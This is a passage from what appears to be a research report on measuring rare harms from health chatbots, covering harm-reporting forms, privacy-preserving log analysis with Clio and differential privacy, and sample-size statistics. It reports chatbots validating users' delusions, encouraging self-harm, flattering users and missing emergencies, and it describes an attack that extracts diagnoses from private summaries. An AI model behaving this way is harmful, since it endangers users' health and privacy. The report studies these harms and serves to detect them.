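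The entries are also hard to count. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for US conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. For 2024, the model found two entries, each about one person. For 2025, it found 12 entries, which it counted as between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 were about individual people, three described safety tests, and three were composites, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its users. Nearly all of the apparent increase must come from the composites.

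Similarly, the OECD's monitor includes an entry on health advice that describes no patient who came to harm. The entry, *AI Chatbots Found to Dispense Inaccurate and Potentially Harmful Medical Advice*, covers studies in which around half of chatbots' answers to health questions were problematic. An AI-generated explanation classifies it as an incident, partly because so many people use chatbots for health questions. Counting such entries as injuries confuses how often chatbots give problematic answers with how often people are harmed.

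Reiter thinks published case reports, like the bromide one, are probably more accurate than the stories on incident websites, and the doctors who write them can usually confirm the diagnosis. But case reports are few and take a long time to appear, and doctors are more likely to write up a strange case than an ordinary one. Bromide poisoning is rare enough to publish, but few journals would publish a case of someone sleeping through a heart attack, which is a much more likely result of bad triage.

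The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, comes closest to a reporting system. Its website has one form for users and another for people close to them. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, September 2026) is an analysis of the accounts the group collected between August 2025 and February 2026. The group removed names and contact details before sending the accounts to researchers at King's College London. The researchers discarded duplicates and accounts with too little detail, which left 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others.

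Two raters with clinical experience read each account and coded whether it mentioned things like delusions, job loss or a hospital stay. A third settled disagreements. They found delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts, and in 50 of those 102 the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Thirty-nine people had gone into hospital and 31 had lost a job. Four people, including relatives, described another person's suicide.

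Morrin and colleagues call their work preliminary signal detection. People chose to send in their stories, often long after the events, and nobody verified a diagnosis or what the chatbot had written. ChatGPT appears in 68 percent of the accounts, which may only reflect how many people use it. The count of delusions is also uncertain, because the two raters initially disagreed about 29 percent of the accounts when judging whether delusions were present. The accounts describe severe harms in enough detail for developers to build tests around them, but they can't show how common such harms are or whether chatbots caused them.

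These accounts may also reveal little about missed emergencies. The symptoms they describe typically lasted four months, long enough for a family to notice and start looking for an explanation, whereas with a stroke a family has only hours.

Anyone designing a better form can learn from the gaps in these accounts. The reported harms mostly began between April and September 2025, and OpenAI admitted in April that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. We can't determine from the accounts whether the update caused some of these cases, because only 86 include a date for when the harm began, and the form for relatives has a field for the chatbot's name but not the model version.

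That form also has no question about earlier diagnoses. Users mentioned a previous psychiatric diagnosis in 55 percent of their accounts, and relatives mentioned one in 9 percent of theirs. This gap could be mostly due to the questions asked.

### Designing a form for chatbots

*Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Jialin Liu and Siru Liu, 2026) proposes adverse-event reporting as one safeguard for health chatbots after release. Whether reporting works will depend on details that look minor, starting with the button for reporting harm.

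Every health conversation should have a button for reporting harm, and it should still work months later, because people often take time to connect a harm to the chatbot's advice. It should be separate from the button for disliking an answer. In the earlier example, suppose that chatbot A's users had also sent 1,200 complaints about rude or boring replies through the same button. Delayed care would then make up 20 of 1,600 reports, or 1.25 percent. The ratio of 4 would fall to 1 and the signal would disappear, even though the number of harm reports had not changed.

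Asking first whether someone was hurt, or got care later than they needed it, could prevent most of these problems. Near misses should have a separate category. A user who ignored bad advice and went to hospital anyway has exposed the same fault as one who stayed at home, and is better able to describe it. The first screen should also tell people who are still unwell how to get help, since some will file a report during the emergency.

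Attaching the chat transcript to the report would have settled much of what the bromide case left open. But a conversation about chest pain may also mention an affair, a visa problem or a child's illness, so users should be able to see what they are about to send and remove parts of it. The form should mark each deletion. Otherwise, a user could remove the message in which the chatbot told them to call an ambulance, and reviewers would not know that anything was missing.

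By default, a report should probably include the current conversation, with an option to add others about the same symptoms. A single conversation is enough for a heart attack that the chatbot mistook for heartburn, but not for a case like Winters's, in which the alleged harm built up over weeks. The developer should keep a copy of the attached conversations with the report in case the user later deletes them. The developer should also ask for separate permission to read the transcript, to share it with outside investigators and to contact the user. People who refuse all three should still be able to submit a report.

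Relatives and clinicians often know things that the user doesn't, but they can't use a report button inside the app if they can't open the account. In the Human Line Project's accounts, 84 percent of relatives and others described the person becoming isolated, compared with 31 percent of users. Users were much better placed to describe what the chatbot did. Twenty of their 95 accounts mentioned that it had encouraged harm, compared with only one of the other 90.

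A public web form would let relatives and clinicians report the outcome without seeing the chats. If reporters could see them, a controlling partner could file a report to read someone's private conversations. Each report could generate a code for the patient, who could enter it in the app to attach the transcript. The codes would also help to catch duplicate reports. If the patient has died, the developer would need a separate procedure for their legal representative. Clinicians have little time, so their form should cover only what they know best, mainly the diagnosis, the dates and whether earlier treatment would have helped. They would need the patient's permission to send identifying information.

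**The fields.** The developer's system should fill in whatever it already knows, which leaves fewer questions for someone who may be ill or grieving.

| Field | Who fills it in | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer's system | Few users know it, and a fault may affect only one version |
| Dates of the advice and the report | The developer's system; the reporter if no chat is attached | Analysts can separate reports that arrived before and after publicity |
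| Advice | The transcript, plus the reporter's own words | What the user understood may differ from what the chatbot wrote |
| Action taken | The user, or someone who was there | A user who ignored the advice was not delayed by it |
| Delay | Calculated from the dates of the advice and of first care | "A long time" can mean an hour or a week |
| Outcome | The reporter, with a clinician's version if there is one | Categories such as hospital admission and death allow quick sorting |

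Under "action taken", the form should also record what the user had planned to do before consulting the chatbot. Someone who was about to leave for hospital is a different case from someone who never considered going. Users' memories of their plans will be unreliable after a bad outcome, but the transcript will sometimes contain the answer.

Every question needs a "don't know" option. Morrin and colleagues could not treat a missing detail as evidence that something hadn't happened, because most people write down only what seems important to them. A free-text box should come before the tick boxes, so that the tick boxes don't influence how people describe what happened. The free-text box will also capture harms that the tick boxes don't anticipate, as in the bromide case.

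Reports should go to both the developer and an outside body. If only the developer receives them, it can compare its own models with each other but not with other companies' chatbots. The proportional reporting ratio needs a database that covers several companies and uses the same codes for all of them. People would also be less likely to suspect an outside body of ignoring bad news. The developer still needs its copy immediately because only it can fix the model. Drug reporting already uses parallel channels like these, which produces duplicate reports.

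### False, strategic and mass-produced reports

Some reports will be mistaken, and a few will be invented. A company could file fake complaints about a competitor's chatbot, or its supporters could hide a real problem with its own chatbot by filing fake complaints about others. In the running example, 100 fake reports of delayed care against chatbot A would raise its ratio from 4 to 19. If those reports were about the other chatbots instead, chatbot A's ratio would fall to 1.4. Checking for copied text won't help much, because a language model can write 100 different, believable reports in minutes.

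A transcript is a better defence against false reports, because the developer can check it against its own records to confirm that the conversation took place and that nobody has edited it. This makes false reports harder to mass-produce, but not impossible. Someone can pretend to have chest pain, collect a bad answer and then report a heart attack that never happened. A matching transcript would confirm what the chatbot wrote, but not that there was a real patient. For serious cases, investigators would have to contact the reporter and ask for evidence such as a discharge letter.

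It also puts the developer in charge of checking whether complaints against itself are genuine. An outside body should be able to audit a sample of the reports, including ones the developer rejected.

Requiring proof at the start would be a worse mistake than letting in some fake reports, because it would deter sick and bereaved people more than determined fraudsters. The form should accept a suspicion, as Yellow Card does, and leave the checking for later. The database should also include reports from lawyers, despite their obvious motive. The complaint by Winters's lawyers contains more detail than most voluntary reports will. The international drug standard also treats reports that arise from litigation as spontaneous reports.

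Analysts can then label each report as unconfirmed, confirmed for the conversation only, or confirmed for both the conversation and the medical outcome. They should calculate the ratio for all reports and again for the confirmed ones, applying the same checks to every chatbot. If chatbot A's ratio is 19 overall but near 4 among reports with a confirmed outcome, fake reports or publicity may have inflated the overall figure, and investigators should start with the confirmed cases.

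## What can developers learn from chat logs while protecting privacy?

People report harm only if they suspect the chatbot caused it, but the developer's logs contain the bad answer whether or not anyone complains. To find it, the developer has to search millions of other people's conversations about their health, most of which contain no bad answers.

Privacy-preserving log analysis extracts totals or patterns from stored conversations while limiting what others learn about any one person. Those others could include engineers at the company, doctors it hires, outside researchers and people who read the published results. A method that protects users from readers of the published results may do nothing to protect them from the company's engineers.

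### From one conversation to a total

In an invented example, a 45-year-old woman tells a chatbot that her calf has been swollen since a long flight and that she now gets out of breath on the stairs. She asks which compression socks to buy. The chatbot recommends a pair and suggests that she mention the swelling at her next check-up. A swollen calf with breathlessness can mean that a clot has reached the lungs, so the chatbot has missed a possible emergency.

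A developer could find it in five steps, which combine parts of systems that companies and researchers have described:

| Step | What it creates | Who could learn about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Select health conversations | A topic label | Nobody, if only software handles the text, but the software has to process every conversation |
| Detect red-flag symptoms | A list of symptoms for each conversation | Staff with access to the database, or anyone who steals it |
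| Judge whether the advice matched the urgency | A verdict, sometimes based on the user's earlier chats | The same people, who might now see a health history |
| Aggregate | Totals, or descriptions of groups | Outside researchers and the public, if the developer publishes them |
| Send a sample to clinicians | Expert verdicts | Clinicians, who read what the user wrote |

Developers can select conversations with a classifier, a model that labels them automatically. It has to cover the whole product because most health conversations happen outside dedicated health features. A classifier that sorts by topic might label the woman's question as shopping.

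Two studies of the same donated ChatGPT histories suggest how much a topic filter could miss. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sorted the conversations by topic and classed 7.7 percent as health. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, excluded the lightest users and used a model to search everything the others had typed for personal health details. The model found such details in about 21 percent of conversations. Many of the additional conversations contain only trivial details, such as an age in a question about exercise, but they would also include emergencies that people mention in passing.

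**Detecting symptoms.** The next classifier looks for dangerous combinations of symptoms, such as a swollen calf with breathlessness, because neither is alarming enough alone. This produces a table of symptoms that is far easier to search than the chats. If account numbers are still attached, the developer has in effect created medical records. It could delete the numbers, but then it could no longer connect conversations from the same person, which matters in cases like Scott Winters's that build up over weeks.

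**Judging the advice.** A larger model then compares the reply with the symptoms. It does this better with the user's history. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study, adding that history raised the share of conversations rated high-risk by 13 to 17 percentage points, and fitness conversations, which had looked among the safest, turned out to be among the riskiest. The woman with the swollen calf, for example, may have mentioned a month ago that she takes the contraceptive pill, which raises the risk of clots. Judging the advice more accurately therefore requires a more detailed profile of the user, which intrudes further on their privacy.

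OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a possible compromise. A model writes short factual notes about earlier conversations. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. So far they cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Extending them to physical symptoms might help with cases like Winters's, though someone would have to decide which of a user's many symptoms to record.

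Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question requires the company's model to name a problem in every conversation, the model will name one, however small. A developer should therefore ask the judge whether the advice matched the urgency, and allow answers such as "no emergency" and "not enough information".

Clinicians need to read a sample of conversations to check whether the judge is right. The sample must include conversations that the system did not flag, because otherwise the clinicians can count false alarms but not missed cases. This step exposes users the most, because a stranger reads their words.

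Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, argue that developers can avoid routine human review by testing classifiers on synthetic and public conversations. But a similar approach caused problems in 2026, when Anthropic let three outside research groups study Claude conversations. The groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to the Claude conversations. The errors were hard to catch because nobody could read those conversations.

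A developer probably can't trust its count of missed emergencies unless clinicians read some real chats. It can limit the harm to privacy by removing names, showing only the relevant exchanges and asking users for permission in advance. People who give permission may differ from those who don't, but that is a smaller problem than never checking.

### Labels and clusters

The simplest way to aggregate is to count labels. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this in its research on ChatGPT use. Software removes identifying details, each classifier assigns labels from a preset list of up to 333, and OpenAI publishes only results aggregated across 100 users.

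Fixed labels produce good counts because developers ask the same question about every conversation, but they only cover problems that somebody thought of in advance. A developer could have a label for missed blood clots but would not have had one for people replacing table salt with sodium bromide.

Totals can also reveal categories that were hidden to protect privacy. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70 percent show low frustration and 29 percent medium. Even if the "high" category is hidden for being too small, a reader can work out that it contains one conversation. The same would happen if a developer published the shares of correct and over-triaged answers for a rare symptom but hid the under-triaged share.

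Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, can find patterns that nobody anticipated. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private information. The woman's might become "asks for advice on compression socks after a flight".
2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers, so that similar summaries have similar numbers, and groups them into clusters.
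3. Clio drops clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Another model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, again without private information.
5. A final model audits the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

In a test on almost 20,000 invented chats, Clio recovered the true mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private data in the final clusters. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, analysing one conversation a week from each of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health would cost about $146,000 a week, so money isn't the main obstacle.

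Anthropic has used Clio to find weak spots in its other safety systems. Its staff looked for clusters that a model rated as concerning but that the safety classifiers rarely flagged, and found that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material. A developer could search for missed emergencies the same way, by looking for clusters where the judge often flags bad advice but the symptom classifier detects no symptoms.

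Clio would probably not find the woman with the swollen calf, though. It would group her conversation with thousands of ordinary questions about socks, because it clusters conversations by what people ask for and not by whether the answer was dangerous. Even if 30 people had nearly identical conversations that formed their own cluster, Clio would remove it under the minimum size of 50 that Annamalai and colleagues used in their tests. Anthropic sometimes merges small clusters into broader topics instead, which would make the 30 conversations hard to pick out.

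Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, even when the consequences are serious. This may get worse, since Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster to improve privacy. The clusters also can't show how common a harm is. Anthropic warns that cluster descriptions tend to exaggerate problems, and recommends measuring prevalence using classifiers with fixed categories.

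When Anthropic looks for people who abuse Claude, it runs Clio without the minimum cluster sizes or the final audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic gives up some privacy protection to find these rare events. A developer looking for missed emergencies would probably have to do the same, but it would be tracing patients rather than suspected spammers.

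### Why differential privacy hides small counts

Clio's privacy depends on models following instructions to leave out private details. Differential privacy instead offers a mathematical guarantee that a published result is almost equally likely whether or not the data include your conversation, so nobody can learn much about you from the result.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, give the standard definition. Let x and x′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains one extra conversation. Let M be a procedure that analyses a dataset and includes some randomness. M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results E,

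**Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ**

and the same holds with x and x′ swapped. The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one conversation can change the probability of any result. If ε is 0.1, one conversation can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely, since e^0.1 is 1.105. The second parameter, δ (delta), is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail, and the simplest methods set it to zero.

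A developer can publish a count in this way by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off equally on both sides. If each person can change the count by at most one, the noise needs a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is about 14 when ε is 0.1.

The noise hardly matters for common events. A count of 50,000 questions about headaches might be published as 50,014. But if the true number of missed blood clots in a week is 5, the published figure will be zero or lower about 30 percent of the time. If the true number is zero, the published figure will be 5 or higher about 30 percent of the time. It would have to reach about 30 before noise alone was an unlikely explanation, since noise would produce a figure that high only 2.5 percent of the time.

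Adding up the weekly counts makes a rare harm easier to detect but weakens the privacy guarantee. If 5 people a week have a missed clot, the total after a year is 260. The noise in 52 weekly counts adds up to a standard deviation of about 102, so the total would stand out, though not by much. The privacy parameter ε also adds up, reaching 5.2 for anyone who might appear in every week's count. A single count of the people affected during the year would keep ε at 0.1 and the noise's standard deviation at 14, but the developer would have to wait a year to publish it.

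A weaker privacy guarantee requires less noise, which makes small counts visible. With ε at 1, the standard deviation of the noise falls to 1.4, and a true count of zero would produce a figure of 5 or more only about once in 300 releases. But one person's data could make a result up to 2.7 times as likely. Deciding whether that is acceptable for a count of missed blood clots requires a judgement about privacy, not just mathematics.

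However, differential privacy applies only to what the developer releases. A safety team inside the company can work with the exact count of 5 and publish the noisy one, so the noise does not excuse a developer for overlooking a rare harm in its own logs. The noise mostly limits what outsiders can check, which matters if they have reason to doubt the developer's account.

Liu and colleagues built Urania, a system similar to Clio, around this guarantee. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters below a threshold. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes each cluster's description using only the most frequent keywords. A rare detail such as "bromide" would reach the description only if it were on the list and still ranked among the most frequent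 keywords after the noise was added.

Researchers disagree about how much usefulness Urania loses because of its privacy guarantee. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), a Google study that describes Urania as part of its methods, reports that evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to ones made without the guarantee. But Annamalai and colleagues point out that Urania performs substantially worse on measures such as how many topics it covers. Coverage matters more for finding missed emergencies, because even a well-written summary of the common topics would leave them out.

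### Attacks on private summaries

Annamalai and colleagues tested whether an outsider could extract someone's medical history from Clio's published descriptions. They built a copy of Clio and hid invented medical chats among 1,000 real ones from WildChat. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and could add their own chats to the data.

When the copy ran on Qwen, a family of Chinese models, the attacker could confidently name the disease in 65 percent of the target chats. With Claude models, for which Anthropic designed Clio's instructions, the share was 17 percent. Nearly all of these confident answers were correct. In another test, the privacy audit flagged none of 163 clusters that had revealed a disease. One model's stated reasons for its high privacy ratings included the absence of names in the descriptions.

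The attack became much harder as the number of conversations grew. With 100,000 conversations, Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it succeeded for 2 percent of targets. That rate is low, but the harm could still be serious for someone whose HIV diagnosis was revealed.

Anthropic considers such attacks possible but impractical. It announces the dates of a study only afterwards, so attackers would not know when to add their chats. Those chats would also have to be selected by random sampling and pass human review. Anthropic also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published clusters and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider attackers who add chats.

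For an occasional research study, Anthropic's argument is fairly convincing. It would be weaker for continuous safety monitoring, because an attacker would not need to guess the dates. The safest course would be to keep written descriptions inside the company and publish only counts with noise. Annamalai and colleagues found that even a very weak differential privacy setting, with ε at 25, reduced the share of correct answers from 100 percent to 48 percent with Claude models. (Kairouz also worked on Urania, the system that performed better in this test.)

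### What companies have measured so far

The largest published study of health conversations is Microsoft's *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026), which analysed more than 500,000 conversations from January 2026. Software first removed names, addresses and similar details. A model then wrote a short English summary of each conversation that left out the user's own words, and the later analysis used these summaries. A classifier sorted the conversations into 12 categories and recorded whom each one was about.

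General health information made up over 40 percent of the conversations. Nearly one in five were about personal symptoms or conditions, and one in seven of those concerned another person, such as a child or parent. In the symptoms category, about a third of the conversations were about new or unexpected symptoms. Questions about symptoms and emotional health became more common in the evening and at night.

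Based on these results, night-time questions about new symptoms seem a good place for a safety team to start looking for harm. Parents' questions about babies may also be worth checking, since a parent describing a baby may leave out more than an adult describing their own pain. But the study didn't classify urgency or evaluate Copilot's answers, so it can't show how many conversations involved an emergency.

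The summaries may also remove the most important evidence. A summary that reads "asks about a headache" would leave out "the worst headache I've ever had", the words that distinguished two similar messages in the Oxford experiment. A developer should therefore run its symptom classifier on the original text before summarising it.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues write that no researcher ever accessed raw conversations. But they also checked their classifier against clinical scientists' labels for a sample of conversations "available for human review". They don't explain how those conversations became available, which users worried about privacy would want to know.

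OpenAI has come closer to counting emergencies, though psychiatric ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week:

- 0.15 percent of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent
- 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania

ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users in 2025, according to a study that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite. At that scale, these small shares would mean over a million people with signs of suicidal planning and about 490,000 with possible psychosis or mania.

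OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, had outside clinicians review them, and used the guides to measure real traffic. It warns that the estimates could change substantially, because small differences in method greatly affect counts of rare events. Its system can't catch a useful share of the true cases without raising some false alarms, which can outnumber the true cases when a condition is rare. OpenAI doesn't give its detectors' error rates, so we can't tell how many of the million were false alarms.

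Clinicians also disagree about what makes a good answer. When OpenAI asked them whether replies to users in distress were desirable, they agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time. They would probably disagree to a similar extent when counting missed medical emergencies in borderline cases, like the asthma attack in the Mount Sinai test.

OpenAI's estimates show that a developer can search a very large number of conversations for a rare danger and publish a total that identifies nobody. The same approach should work for chest pain, but it would be harder in one respect, because the system would have to both detect the emergency and judge whether the reply conveyed enough urgency.

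Akpinar and colleagues at Microsoft tried to reduce how much of the conversation a detector needs. They looked for eight chatbot behaviours that might contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to have emotions or presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships. Their detectors assess the chatbot's replies, not the user's messages, which are usually more sensitive.

Models produced and labelled 47,062 replies, and a person checked a selection of the labels. The study's best detector has two stages. A classifier that takes little compute picks out suspicious replies, and a large language model checks only those. On replies that the person had labelled, an average of 86 percent of the detector's flags were correct (its positive predictive value), and it flagged 76 percent of true cases (its sensitivity). On a sample from WildChat, the first stage cut the large model's checks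 by 97 percent.

The detector's accuracy varied on real conversations from other sources. About 97 percent of its flags were correct in a small public set of replies from chats involving delusions. The estimate was 76 percent for chats with Replika, a companion app, but this figure is uncertain because the sample was small. The researchers checked only flagged replies, so they could not estimate how many cases the detector missed in either set.

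Replies alone would not be enough to find missed emergencies, because "Rest and drink plenty of water" is good advice for a cold but terrible for meningitis. The two-stage design could still limit exposure. A lightweight classifier could pick out replies that reassure the user without mentioning urgent care, such as the message telling Winters that his groin pain was "not something dangerous". A second model would then process what the user had written in those conversations only. The other conversations would still be in the logs, but nobody would have created a list of symptoms from them.

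### The case against monitoring, and the reply

The strongest reason for caution is how much people reveal. Zaman and Hoque analysed 179,057 of the donated conversations, from 1,057 people. They rated about 3.6 percent of the conversations as a high or extreme privacy risk. Their scale covers details such as named hospitals, patient record numbers and stigmatised conditions such as HIV or drug use. Users shared identifiers such as a patient record number in 632 conversations.

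Zaman and Hoque also examined 7,051 notes that ChatGPT's memory feature had saved about these users. In over 95 percent of cases, they found that the user's preceding message had not asked ChatGPT to remember anything. A temporary complaint could stay on record as a description of the user, as in a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". OpenAI had changed how memory works by September 2026, and people could switch the old version off. But a monitoring system that stores red-flag symptoms could create the same problem. The woman with the swollen calf might turn out to have a pulled muscle, while a database still listed her as a possible case of pulmonary embolism.

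Such a database could leak. Some users might also leave out details that a good answer depends on, such as drinking or an abortion, if they think a stranger may read their chats, so monitoring could make the advice worse. Consent is another problem. Zaman and Hoque's participants agreed to donate their chats, but Microsoft didn't ask Copilot's users individually. It didn't classify its analysis as research on human subjects, partly because the analysis was not designed to produce generalisable knowledge, yet Costa-Gomes and colleagues published the results in the journal *Nature Health*.

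Chat logs can't protect users from bad advice if they go unread. OpenAI stored Winters's conversations for weeks while, according to his lawyers, the advice kept him in his recliner. He bore the privacy risk of having his health history on a company's servers but got no safety benefit. If the worry is about storage, the remedy is to store less. Field reported in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* that Anthropic was extending its retention period to five years for users who don't opt out of training. A company that keeps a chat about chest pain that long to improve its models can't easily argue that a safety check on it is too intrusive.

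Deleting all chat logs quickly would also cause problems, because reports of harm can arrive months later and a user's later messages sometimes reveal what happened. A reasonable compromise would be to check conversations within a few days, keep only anonymous labels to calculate totals, and keep flagged transcripts for a fixed period under strict access rules.

A weekly total may protect the next person if the developer fixes the fault, but it can't help the woman who is short of breath tonight. To help her, the system would have to detect the mistake within minutes and send a warning to her account. This would be the most useful form of monitoring, but also the most intrusive, because the developer would be acting on a guess about one identifiable person's health.

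### Conversations that never reach the analysis

Deleted chats can make a chatbot look safer than it is. Suppose that 10 million health conversations include 1,000 missed emergencies, a rate of 100 per million. Users delete 5 percent of all conversations but 30 percent of those with missed emergencies, perhaps because they are embarrassed or don't want to be reminded. A developer analysing the remaining chats would find 700 missed emergencies in 9.5 million conversations, or about 74 per million. The developer could avoid this error by labelling conversations soon after they end, adding the labels to an anonymous total, and leaving that total unchanged when users delete their chats. It should tell users about this, since many will assume that deleting a chat removes every trace of it.

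Opting out of training is different from opting out of monitoring. When Tamkin and colleagues introduced Clio, Anthropic analysed people's conversations even though it did not train its models on them by default. If users could refuse all monitoring, those with the most stigmatised conditions might be the most likely to do so, and harms to them would be the hardest to detect. A fairer policy would let people refuse human review and the linking of their conversations, but would include everyone in anonymous counts.

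Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded enterprise, educational and commercial accounts, and Anthropic's published Clio research leaves out business customers, many of whom use Anthropic's models to run their own apps. If one of them sells a symptom checker, an emergency that the app missed would not appear in such an analysis, even if the underlying model was at fault. The company that sells the app would have to monitor its own logs and tell the model's developer what it found.

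## How much data does it take to detect a rare harm?

Suppose a developer has complete logs and pays clinicians to read 100 randomly chosen conversations, and they find no missed emergencies. This is limited evidence of safety, because even if the chatbot missed an emergency in one of every 100 conversations, there would be a 37 percent chance that the sample contained no missed emergencies.

### What zero cases can show

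If a harm occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance that one conversation is free of it is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent conversations are all free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5 percent chance:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

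**p ≈ 3/n**

Under the rule of three, zero cases in 100 conversations means the true rate is probably below 3 in 100, or 3 percent. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, a developer would need 300,000 conversations with no cases. Drug companies use the same rule when a trial records no cases of a suspected side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The result is a probable upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower.

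The usual formula for a margin of error fails when there are no cases, because it gives a margin of zero, as if the clinicians had proved that the harm never happens. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) recommends keeping some uncertainty in such cases and gives an exact two-sided limit, 1 − 0.025^(1/n). For 100 conversations, the limit is 3.6 percent, slightly higher than the rule of three gives, because it leaves a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end.

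In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, Google's experimental chatbot for taking medical histories and suggesting diagnoses, at a primary care clinic in Boston. Each of 100 patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Doctors watched every conversation live, with instructions to stop it if, for example, the advice might cause clinical harm, and they stopped none of the 100.

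By the rule of three, the true rate of safety stops could still be near 3 percent. After the first 50 of the 100 conversations, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies were slow, so the upper bound for either model alone is about 6 percent.

The zero also depends on what counts as an event. Three times, a doctor spoke to the patient without stopping the session: once to rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when to seek emergency care, and once to correct a date. If the two remarks about emergencies count as events, the rate is 2 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.2 to 7 percent.

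None of these figures applies to missed emergencies. Clinic staff had already screened out patients who needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE's ability to handle real-world emergencies "remains unstudied". For missed emergencies, n is close to zero, so the rule of three gives no useful bound.

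They also consider 100 patients enough to measure safety. That seems fair for a feasibility study, since a sample that size would almost certainly have exposed a chatbot that alarmed doctors one time in ten. The supervision was also unusually thorough. But a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could harm many people at rates too low to detect in 100 patients.

The upper bound on a failure rate also depends on which conversations are in the denominator. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited Ash, a mental health chatbot whose maker employs most of them. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing any automated verdicts. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. The paper reports an upper bound of 0.5 percent, based on zero failures in all 600 conversations rather than in those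 six.

But Ash had only six opportunities to fail. Zero failures in six is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39 percent among the conversations that mattered. (A larger search of 20,000 conversations, in which an AI judge helped choose what clinicians read, found three about self-harm where Ash had offered no crisis resources.)

The rule of three also assumes that the conversations are independent, but conversations with the same user may have correlated outcomes. A similar problem arises in dentistry when children receive several fluoride treatments, and *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* calculates the bound for several degrees of correlation. If 1,000 users have ten conversations each, and all ten turn out the same way for any given user, the developer has 1,000 independent observations instead of 10,000, and the bound rises from 0.03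 to 0.3 percent.

### Comparing two versions of a model

Often a developer needs to know whether a new model is more dangerous than the old one. Suppose the old version misses one emergency per 100,000 conversations and the new one misses two. A standard formula gives the number of conversations needed from each version:

**n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Setting z₁ to 1.96 keeps the chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist at 5 percent. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The calculation is then:

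**n = 7.85 × 0.00003 / 0.00001² ≈ 2.4 million**

In samples of that size, we would expect about 24 missed emergencies from the old version and 47 from the new one. The comparison depends almost entirely on those few dozen cases, so rarer harms require more conversations to produce enough cases. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 per 1,000 would take only about 24,000 conversations per version. Smaller rises are much harder to detect, and a rise from 1 to 1.1 per 100,000 would take about 165 million conversations per version.

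OpenAI could collect 2.4 million health conversations in about 80 minutes if each of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health in a week had just one conversation. A company whose app handles 10,000 conversations a day would need eight months for each version, and it might have retired both versions by then. Small companies would have to pool their data or settle for detecting only large increases. These figures assume a single test. A team that repeats the test every week needs a stricter threshold, which requires more data.

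But all of this assumes that somebody can recognise every missed emergency. Reading 4.8 million conversations is impractical, so the developer has to rely on a classifier, which will make some mistakes.

### Why most flags are false

Take a million conversations that include 100 missed emergencies. A classifier with 90 percent sensitivity and 99.9 percent specificity would sort them roughly like this:

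| | Missed emergency | No missed emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 998,900 | 998,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The positive predictive value is 90 ÷ 1,090, so about 8 percent of the conversations the classifier flags are missed emergencies. The value is low even though the classifier wrongly flags only one ordinary conversation in 1,000, because ordinary conversations outnumber missed emergencies 10,000 to 1.

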